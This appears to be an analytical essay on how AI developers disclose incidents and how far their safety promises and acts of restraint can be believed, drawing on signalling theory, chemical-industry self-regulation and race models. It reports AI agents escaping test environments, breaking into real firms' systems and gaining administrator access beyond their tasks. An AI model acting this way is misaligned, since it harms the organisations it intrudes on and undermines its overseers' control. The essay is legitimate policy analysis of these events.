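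Google, which did not claim to be investigating, said that the incidents did not warrant public disclosure because they had caused no harm, and compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders for finding security flaws, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* adds that Google did not regard the incidents as misalignment, because its model stopped each time it identified the systems as real. Google did tell the affected companies and the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

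Jack Cable, who runs the AI security company Corridor, disputed Google's view that its model had acted appropriately, saying the underlying problem was that models were going beyond their limits and carrying out real cyberattacks. Anthropic's conduct also counts against Google's reasoning. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, the model likewise stopped after concluding that its target was real, and Anthropic still disclosed the incident. If a company reports only incidents that caused harm, outsiders get no evidence from near misses.

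Developers have no agreed definition of a reportable incident. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said there is no clear standard for reporting misalignment. This was a weak defence for its silence about the German-language wiki incident, which CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* says OpenAI chose not to disclose until Reuters did. On September 16, OpenAI published its own reporting framework and six previously undisclosed examples of misalignment. Judged only by the number of known incidents, OpenAI's safety record would have looked worse that day, even though its reporting had improved.

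Anthropic's count also rose because it searched for incidents. The earliest of its first three incidents was about three months old when staff found it by searching 141,006 test runs. That search missed a fourth incident, from January, because it left out a set of test sessions that Anthropic identified in August. The first search therefore found three of the four known intrusions, and the true share is lower if any others remain undiscovered. Muncaster reports that Anthropic has since searched 481 million transcripts. A developer that had not searched would have had nothing to publish in July or September, and its record would look better than Anthropic's.

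Victims are not a dependable check on what companies report, because they don't always notice an incident. Hugging Face noticed its intruders and announced the breach before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. But neither of the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach by July 30 had noticed anything.

On October 15, India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, announced that AI companies had told it of agents that exceeded their assigned tasks during research and testing and entered the live systems of Indian organisations. Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* reports that the agents read business records, including personal data and confidential material. Khaleej Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026) reports that no victim had detected the access and that the AI company reported it in every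 case.

The Indian disclosures were voluntary, which counts in favour of the companies that made them, but CERT-In named neither the companies nor the victims. The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* quotes an unnamed senior official who identified the developers as OpenAI and Anthropic and said their warnings had helped limit the damage. Neither company answered the newspaper's request for comment. The public can learn from an anonymous announcement that such intrusions are more common than it had known, but without names, outsiders cannot take the intrusions or the candour into account when judging a particular developer.

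### Cruise and the price of concealment

A company with an undisclosed incident faces a choice between a certain cost now and a possible cost later. If it cares only about its own interests, it will disclose when:

cost of disclosing < chance of discovery × cost of discovered concealment

Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a company $10 million, and being caught concealing it would cost $100 million. Disclosure then has the lower expected cost only if the chance of being caught is above 10%.

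Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, shows how much a company can lose if regulators conclude that it withheld facts about an incident. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's early public account described the human driver's part but left out the dragging. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits. It accused Cruise of misrepresenting the safety of its technology and of not showing officials the part of the video with the dragging.

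Cruise disputed this and hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The lawyers reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the whole video for officials, but a poor internet connection had interfered. The employees had not mentioned the dragging aloud because they were relying on the video to show it. The lawyers did not find that Cruise had intended to deceive the regulators, but they blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards officials.

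Cruise withdrew its driverless cars nationwide, its chief executive resigned and about a quarter of its staff lost their jobs. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator over incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business, though it also cited the cost of expansion and growing competition.

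The fines were small compared with the billions of dollars General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more, and regulators could take them away because Cruise needed their permission to operate. AI developers generally don't need a permit to train a general-purpose model or run it internally, so a regulator who discovers a concealed incident has none to suspend. Developers can still lose customers, and publicly traded ones can face lawsuits over what they left out. But in a case like Google's, where the victims were told and no law clearly required a public statement, a company that is found out may face little more than a few days of bad press. A rational company would then disclose only if it thought discovery very likely or valued its reputation for candour.

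### What the law makes companies report

California and the European Union both require developers to report certain incidents to officials. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

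- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

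The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. These definitions help explain why state officials judged that the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold. The breach injured nobody, and only the fourth category, which covers deceptive models, requires no actual harm. An intrusion in which the model reads some files and stops, as in Google's account, is even further below the threshold.

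The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. It counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, to a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or to serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for a first report, which run from the time the company learns of its model's involvement:

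| Kind of incident | Deadline under the EU code |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The code comes closer than SB 53 to covering the intrusions of 2026 because it lists cybersecurity breaches as a separate category. A company still has to decide whether a breach was serious, though. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code when it appeared in 2025, but Meta declined.

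Neither set of rules requires much public disclosure. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary from 2027, but it will combine the reports and remove the names, so it will have the same limitation as CERT-In's announcement. The EU does not require the AI Office to publish the reports it receives. A hospital choosing a chatbot supplier therefore won't learn which developers have the most incidents, though officials may.

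The duties also mainly raise one term of the reporting formula, the chance that a company discloses an incident to the government. The deadlines start only when the company discovers the incident or learns of its model's part in it, so a developer that never searches its old test runs doesn't have to report the incidents it would have found there. Fines might discourage searching if a company expected to find many reportable incidents. SB 53 limits the penalty to $1 million per violation, which is small for a developer with billions of dollars in revenue.

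*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a broader scheme, in which developers would report near misses and dangerous capabilities as well as actual harm. Governments would receive the most information. Other developers and independent experts would see information about risks and safeguards, but not commercially sensitive details of how a company builds its models. Developers could read each other's reports only if they contributed their own, which would give each company a reason to take part. Seeing competitors' near misses would also give a developer less reason to fear that it was the only one admitting to them. Customers and the public would still depend on what officials and experts chose to pass on.

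### Incidents inside the company

Public databases can't replace companies' own reports, because they leave out most of what happens before a model is released. The AI Incident Database, one of the best known, contained more than 2,000 reports when Kolt and colleagues wrote, but it covered only tangible harm from systems already in use and did not track near misses.

Developers use their most capable models internally first, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, said that models inside the companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing. He suggested that running them without cyber safeguards might have contributed to some of the recent incidents, though he did not point to a particular one. He added that published test results may not represent the conditions in which the companies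 use the models. Developers have a reason to remove safeguards during some tests, because they need to see what a model does without them to learn how dangerous it could be. But if an accident happens during such a test, the public record describes a different setup from the one involved.

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. None of the system cards OpenAI had published for its products described how that prototype behaved. The public learned of it because its agents broke into Hugging Face, which was able to detect them. In the same weeks, the agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, an intrusion with no outside victim to report it. It became public only because OpenAI, which also gave METR access to investigate, included it in its account of the larger incident. If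 the agents had never left OpenAI's network, the company could have repaired the damage without telling anyone, and its public record would not have shown the incident.

The EU's AI Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market, so it may not cover a prototype that stays inside the company. However, the Hugging Face breach also involved agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not a prototype. SB 53 goes further by requiring large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The developers write these assessments themselves, and the law exempts the summaries from public records requests.

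## Promises, costly restraint and the motives behind them

Incident reports describe what has already gone wrong. Developers also promise to behave well in future, and sometimes they hold back a model or turn down a contract for the sake of safety. Most promises are cheap talk, the economists' term for statements that are as easy to make when they are false as when they are true. Giving up revenue can be more informative, but only under conditions that the economist Michael Spence worked out in the 1970s.

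### Spence's signalling model

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered employers who cannot tell in advance how productive an applicant will be. In his example, workers in one group are worth 1 to an employer and workers in another are worth 2. Education makes nobody more productive, but an amount y of it costs the less productive group y, in money and effort, and the more productive group only y/2.

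Suppose employers pay 2 to workers with a required amount of education, y\*, and 1 to everyone else. Getting that education costs a less productive worker y\* and a more productive worker y\*/2. Since it raises the wage by 1, less productive workers won't get it if y\* is above 1, and more productive workers will if y\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups. At 1.5, for example, education costs the less productive 1.5 and the more productive 0.75. Only the more productive get it, which confirms the employers' belief that educated workers are more productive.

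The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Let B be what a company gains when outsiders believe it is careful, such as extra customers, cheaper capital or lighter regulation. An act of restraint separates careful companies from careless ones if:

cost to a careful company < B < cost to a careless company

Suppose a company gains B = 10 by delaying a model for more testing, and that the delay costs a careful company 4 and a careless one 14. The careful company comes out 6 ahead by delaying, while the careless one would lose 4, so only the careful one delays. The careful company's cost might be lower because it had planned most of the testing anyway, whereas the careless company would have to hire testers and give up sales it was counting on. If the delay cost both companies 4, both would do it, and if it cost both 14, neither would. A sacrifice, however large, is therefore a credible signal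 of care only if it would cost a careless company more than a careful one.

Real companies of each kind differ in their costs, so few acts perfectly separate careful companies from careless ones. Suppose that careful companies' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8, and careless companies' costs between 8 and 20. The averages are still 4 and 14, but some careless companies can now afford to imitate careful ones. The table shows how many do so as B rises.

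| Gain from being thought careful (B) | Careful companies that act | Careless companies that act | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the company is careful, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 17% | 6 | 86% |
| 14 | 100% | 50% | 2 | 67% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |

Good behaviour is weaker evidence of good motives when the reward for it is larger. A company about to sell shares to the public may gain far more from a reputation for care than it would in an ordinary year, so outsiders should give its good behaviour less weight then.

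The AI industry differs from Spence's model in two ways. In the model, employers learn how productive people are after hiring them, which corrects any mistaken belief about what education indicates. Outsiders seldom learn how careful an AI developer was, so they can misread a signal for years. Spence also assumed that job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. AI developers make safety claims with every new model, and a developer caught lying will find it harder to persuade people next time, so even a claim that is easy to make carries some weight if outsiders can check it later.

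Signalling can also be wasteful. If half the workers in Spence's example are in each group and nobody can signal, everyone earns the average, 1.5. If employers instead require 1.5 units of education for the higher wage, the more productive workers earn 2 but spend 0.75 on education, leaving them with 1.25. Careful developers could similarly pay for demonstrations that impress outsiders without making any model safer.

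### GPT-4, Claude and the OpenAI board

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea of costly signals to AI. It defines them as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer political, reputational or financial harm if it fails to follow through, and describes four mechanisms.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | AI example |
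|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks a public commitment | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | In the future | Continuing verification of AI systems, or accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover some of the cost later | Investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret |

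Each of these mechanisms can fail. A commitment to test models ties a company's hands only if somebody would notice a breach and penalize the company for it. A rich but careless company can afford a testing laboratory. Interpretability research may also lead to better products, which would give even a careless company a commercial reason to fund it. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that companies may think about these costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional.

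One of the report's case studies compares OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card describing the model's risks and the company's efforts to reduce them. CSET judged that the card was less successful as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Anthropic delayed releasing its chatbot Claude until another company had put out a similarly capable product. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, CSET wrote that this showed a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

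Anthropic's delay was probably the greater sacrifice, since it gave up the chance to launch first. But the comparison depends on why Anthropic waited. A young company that doubted its product would sell, or lacked the computers to serve millions of users, might also have waited and could later have called the delay caution.

Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was on OpenAI's board at the time. Futurism, citing *The New York Times*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reprimanded her in an email. He said the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. Toner later said that matters had reached a crisis point after the paper, but she gave a broader reason for the dismissal. According to Fortune (2024), she said the four directors who voted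 to dismiss Altman had concluded, after years of innocuous-sounding explanations, that they could not believe what he told them. If she is right, even directors with a legal duty to oversee a developer can struggle to judge its leaders' statements, and customers and officials have much less access.

### Why honest companies hesitate

Scholars of international relations have studied the similar problem of how a state can convince others that it means no harm. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that this is harder than making a credible threat. A government that publicly threatens to fight over territory will look weak if it backs down, but one that intends to fight won't back down, so the threat hurts only a government that is bluffing. But a peaceful government that cuts its army to reassure a neighbour becomes more vulnerable to everyone else, even though it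 is sincere.

Honest states therefore hesitate to send strong signals of reassurance, and hostile states can easily copy the weak ones. Yoder drew this conclusion from the kinds of signal that other scholars had described. He does not claim that reassurance is impossible, and he considers it an open empirical question how often states use each kind of signal.

AI developers are also trying to reassure people, but a developer that stops training a model falls behind its competitors whether or not its intentions are good. In the earlier example, this could raise the careful company's cost from 4 to more than 10, and then it would not act either. So if a developer makes no dramatic sacrifice, that is only weak evidence that it is careless.

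Yoder also argues that a rising state has the most reason to cooperate while stronger states can still hold it back, so its conduct now may be a poor guide to how it will behave later. A developer that still needs investors, regulators and public goodwill is in a similar position. Yoder adds that hawkish voters are unlikely to punish a leader who goes back on a concession to an adversary. Investors have just as little reason to punish a developer for abandoning an expensive promise, such as Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, which it dropped in February 2026.

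### A pledge that was cheap to join

The American chemical industry's experience shows what can happen when a safety pledge costs little and nobody enforces it. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

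The codes listed areas companies had to work on but set no specific targets. One required continuing reductions in waste, for example, but a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the association the result, signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

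In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members behaved better than other companies. They used emissions reports that factories had to file with the US Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996.

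Large and well-known companies were more likely to join the programme, but so were companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business, so an outsider who took membership as a sign of low pollution would have been misled. In the main analysis, members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but that method could detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about saying that the programme had made members worse, but more confident that it had not made them improve faster.

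Another limitation of the study, which also affects AI incident counts, is that members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. But King and Lenox also noted that a shared pledge can hide real differences between companies. Without a shared code, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn from the differences. If all companies adopt the same code, it acts as a "smoke screen". Economists call this pooling, because careful and careless companies behave alike where outsiders can see them.

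Later research found mixed effects. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried to correct statistically for the fact that companies chose whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants. However, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

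One possible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Companies might have followed the safety codes because the codes were useful to them, and neglected the pollution codes because nobody enforced them. If AI developers behave the same way, a voluntary safety framework will do most to prevent the failures that would hurt the developer itself.

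King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the chemical industry later strengthened the programme with third-party checks and a system for disciplining members, and that his more recent research suggests these changes helped. Certification by an independent third party became mandatory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. Joining then had a cost, which would have been highest for the companies that had done the least.

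### Acts of restraint in 2026

AI developers made several visible sacrifices in 2026. One way to judge them, based on Spence's model, is to ask what the developer gave up in each case, whether a careless company would have done the same, and what else might explain the decision.

On April 7, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not release the model to the public. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap* explains that the model was so good at hacking that Anthropic considered a broad release irresponsible. Anthropic instead gave access to selected technology partners through Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their defences before less responsible groups had similar models.

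By limiting the release, Anthropic gave up revenue that outsiders can't estimate well. A careless company might have released the model with a few filters, but it might also have held the model back, since a wave of break-ins traced to its product could have brought lawsuits and new laws. Anthropic also got valuable publicity, because calling a model too dangerous to sell implies that it is very powerful. And the restriction applied only to outsiders, while Anthropic's own staff were already using the model widely. The limited release is some evidence of care, but commercial and legal motives could explain much of it.

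**Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms.** Early in 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted to use Claude without the limits in Anthropic's usage policy, and threatened to designate the company a "supply chain risk" if it did not agree. When Anthropic refused, the department made the designation and cut off commercial ties, and Anthropic said it would sue, as The Information's *AI Agenda* reported in March.

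The refusal is stronger evidence than the limited release of Mythos Preview, because Anthropic knew about the threat before it refused and then suffered the consequences. A company that cared only about revenue would have had good reason to sign. But there are other possible explanations. Anthropic may have thought the government was bluffing, or expected to win in court, where The Information judged that it had a strong case. It may also have feared that employees would quit if it gave in, or hoped that other customers would admire its stand. If so, Anthropic expected the refusal to do it less harm than it did.

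The refusal is also little evidence of Anthropic's technical competence. Spence observed that a signal can be informative for some jobs and not for others, because how hard it is to send may be related to one ability and not another. Turning down a military contract is harder for a company without firm principles, but not for one that is bad at containing its agents. Claude models broke into other organisations' systems in January and again from April, a few weeks before and after the dispute. An observer could reasonably become more confident in Anthropic's intentions because of the refusal and less confident in its containment because of the intrusions.

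OpenAI paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, it paused training of its most advanced models again after further incidents. Such pauses delay future products and leave expensive staff and computers with less to do, although a company can move some of them to other work.

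OpenAI had strong reasons to pause even if it cared little about safety. Its agents had broken into another company, and a second breach could have brought lawsuits and tougher regulation. It also had to repair its containment before it could train agents without losing control of them again. A careless company might well have stopped for a while too, so the pauses mainly show that OpenAI was not reckless enough to carry on regardless. They would be stronger evidence of concern for safety if OpenAI had made them before an incident, or if outsiders could verify which training had stopped and what had to change before it resumed.

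OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope during internal tests. This decision appears more informative than the pauses, because OpenAI acted on a test result before any customer had the model. A careless company could have explained away the result, added a warning and launched on time.

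Even so, a model that exceeds its instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. Business customers don't want an agent that changes files it was told to leave alone, and OpenAI could have faced claims for the damage. A careless company would therefore have lost less by shelving this model than by shelving one that worked well for paying customers but endangered other people. The public also learned of the decision when OpenAI badly needed to look responsible. Outsiders would learn more if they knew how many earlier models had failed similar tests and what OpenAI did with them.

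On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for new rules and slower development in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX endorsed a potential pause that weekend. Global markets dipped the following Monday as investors considered what a slowdown would do to the economy.

A company that endorses a potential pause gives up nothing until the pause begins. In June, Anthropic proposed a worldwide system for suspending frontier development, on condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. Daily Sabah reported that many people thought this condition would be nearly impossible to meet soon. OpenAI suggested an international body that could slow development if necessary. At the time, both companies were releasing new models about every four to six weeks.

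A conditional promise can be sincere. A careful company might refuse to stop alone because a less careful one would take its place. But a careless company could make the same promise if it expected the condition never to be met, so the endorsements barely distinguish careful companies from careless ones. The main exception was Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which did not depend on what its rivals did. The market dip suggests that talk of a pause might have had some cost for companies hoping to sell shares, though the dip affected the whole market.

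An employee's resignation can be a stronger signal than an endorsement. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned in September and called for a pause in development to keep superhuman systems from escaping their makers' control. Giving up a job at a leading developer suggests that he believed what he said. But this is evidence about his own beliefs, and his feeling that he had to leave doesn't count in Anthropic's favour.

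### Marketing, regulatory capture and sincerity

Critics have offered two main explanations for the companies' warnings, the first of which is marketing. Gary Marcus, an academic known for criticising AI hype, said the talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", according to Daily Sabah, meaning publicity before a company first sells shares to the public. He saw it as an effort to address the public backlash against AI.

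The timing is consistent with a financial motive. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced in early June that they had filed preliminary applications to sell shares, and they discussed slowing down the industry in the same month. Olson reports that when Amodei published his essay in September, observers expected Anthropic to seek $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. Anthropic filed its prospectus in October. Describing a risk at length in a prospectus also helps protect a company legally, because investors who lose money will find it harder to claim that the company hid the risk.

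But the warnings began before the share offerings. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI has proposed an international authority for AI, modelled on the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, since 2023. The offerings may have led the companies to speak more forcefully, or to time their warnings, without being the reason they hold these views.

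The second explanation is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the Trump administration on AI, accuses Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to get governments to adopt rules that push out its competitors. Yann LeCun, a French AI researcher, has made similar arguments. Sacks and Bill Gurley, another venture capitalist, also point out that a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could preserve their lead.

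This objection is harder to answer, because one would expect a long history of asking for regulation both from a company that was worried about the risks and from one that wanted protection from competitors. The design of the rules is better evidence of motive. Rules that apply only to the largest developers mostly burden the companies asking for them, while a licence that every newcomer needs would protect those companies. A pause could do either. It would delay the leaders, but if it also stopped smaller rivals and freely available models from catching up, the leaders would keep their position at little risk.

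Some critics have financial interests of their own. Olson notes that executives such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Microsoft's Satya Nadella have embraced open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, and that some US companies use them to save money and protect themselves against competition from frontier developers. New rules could restrict these models. A critic's financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but outsiders should treat that interest as they treat a developer's.

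Other critics think the companies are talking about the wrong dangers. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the debate about threats to humanity was pushing aside risks that already exist, including the use of AI in war. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, points to job losses, surveillance and the concentration of power. Their complaint suggests that a developer's motives can also be tested by whether it accepts limits on the products that earn it money now as readily as it discusses limits on future ones. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms does better on this test than any of the September endorsements.

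The companies' defenders and critics often argue about sincerity, which is compatible with profit. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, said that Amodei was surely sincere and that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". For an outsider, the business benefit weakens the proposals as evidence even if Amodei is sincere, because a company that didn't share his concerns would also have had a reason to make the same proposals. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, which doesn't imply that the company is careless.

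OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois answered the criticism by pointing to the company's recent training pause, and said that safe development starts with what companies do themselves. This is a better reply than a list of past statements, because pausing requires a company to give something up. But the reply is weakened by the fact that OpenAI paused after its agents had caused trouble. The share sales may provide further evidence, because if Marcus is right, the companies should say less about slowing down once investors have bought the shares. It would be hard to accuse a developer of marketing if it then gave up a profitable release without an incident forcing it to.

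## Why racing makes safety claims less informative

Holding back a profitable release costs a developer most when a rival is about to launch something similar. Racing therefore changes what outsiders can learn from a developer's restraint and from its safety claims, which are its own statements that a system, or its way of releasing systems, is safe enough. The argument that racing makes this evidence less informative has four steps:

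1. Racing raises the price of caution, because a delay can cost a developer its lead.
2. Racing raises the reward for seeming safe, because worried customers and investors have other developers to choose from.
3. Careful developers therefore drop some precautions, careless ones imitate others, and the two come to look alike.
4. Safety claims then have likelihood ratios closer to 1.

Economists and AI researchers have studied the disadvantages of caution in the most detail. The benefits of seeming safe are harder to measure. When both increase, careful and careless developers may still behave differently.

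### The price of caution

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explained how a race can lead companies to spend less on safety even when they would rather not. Safety testing takes time, staff and money that could speed up development. If coming second is worth less than coming first, a company gains by moving some effort from safety to speed. Its rivals can then expect to finish lower, so they do the same. The companies end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with more dangerous products.

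*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models a race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so when e is 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

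Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is ε × se/µ. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

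The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With e and µ both at 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity, e, lowers those figures to 0% and 60%.

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas with e = 1. Differences in capability matter more when µ is 4 than when it is 1, and a team gains less by skimping on safety.

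| What each team knows | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 4 | 5 teams, µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% |

In every column, more knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous or leaves it equally dangerous. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks. When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, so a leader with a close rival takes few precautions. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. At µ = 10, the risk then falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

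All the teams in this model care equally about avoiding a disaster. If e and µ are both 1 and the teams know nothing about capabilities, a team would choose a safety level of 1 if it were alone, 0.5 with one rival and 0.2 with four. An outsider who saw the team reduce its precautions might conclude that it had become reckless, when only the number of rivals had changed.

The model assumes a single race with one prize, but Askell and colleagues give reasons to doubt that AI development works this way. Companies that arrive later can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for regulation to settle. AI development may also be an ongoing contest to stay ahead, with no final winner. In that case, the pressure to trade safety for speed is greatest when companies are close together and weaker for a leader with a long lead. Frontier developers' rapid releases in 2026 suggest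 that the leaders were close, but also that a month's lead may have been too short to be worth much.

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make selling an unsafe drug expensive. The teams in Armstrong's model face no such penalties, and carelessness hurts them only if they win and cause a disaster. Racing therefore puts cautious companies at the greatest disadvantage when first place is valuable, rivals are close and nobody outside the race penalises corner-cutting.

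### The reward for seeming safe

The signalling example based on Spence's model shows how these pressures affect what outsiders can learn. A company gained 10 in reputation by delaying a model for more testing. A careful company lost 4 by delaying and a careless one lost 14, so only the careful one delayed. Suppose that racing adds 8 to both losses. The careful company would now lose 12 to gain 10, so it stops delaying, and outsiders can no longer tell it from the careless one. If the losses instead stay at 4 and 14 but the gain in reputation rises to 16, the careless company also benefits from delaying, so both companies delay and outsiders again can't tell them apart.

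| Situation | Benefit of seeming careful | Cost to careful company | Cost to careless company | Who delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No race | 10 | 4 | 14 | Careful only |
| Caution costs more | 10 | 12 | 22 | Neither |
| Seeming careful pays more | 16 | 4 | 14 | Both |
| Both changes | 16 | 12 | 22 | Careful only |

The last row shows a gap in the argument. If racing raises both the cost of caution and the value of a reputation for care, the two effects can cancel out. With 8 added to both companies' costs, a delay still distinguishes the two companies as long as the benefit is between 12 and 22. Racing makes a delay uninformative only if one effect is much larger than the other, or if racing changes the two companies' costs by different amounts.

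Racing could well change the two companies' costs of delay by different amounts. A careful developer that thinks its rivals are reckless fears what they would do if they won, while a careless one fears only the lost sales. If racing added 12 to the careful company's cost and 2 to the careless company's, a delay would cost each of them 16, and no benefit of any size could make delaying worthwhile for one but not the other. OpenAI made a commitment in 2018 that would reduce the careful developer's fear. It promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared its values, and to help it instead, if that project came close to building human-level general AI first. But a developer that distrusts all its rivals would not think any of their projects qualified.

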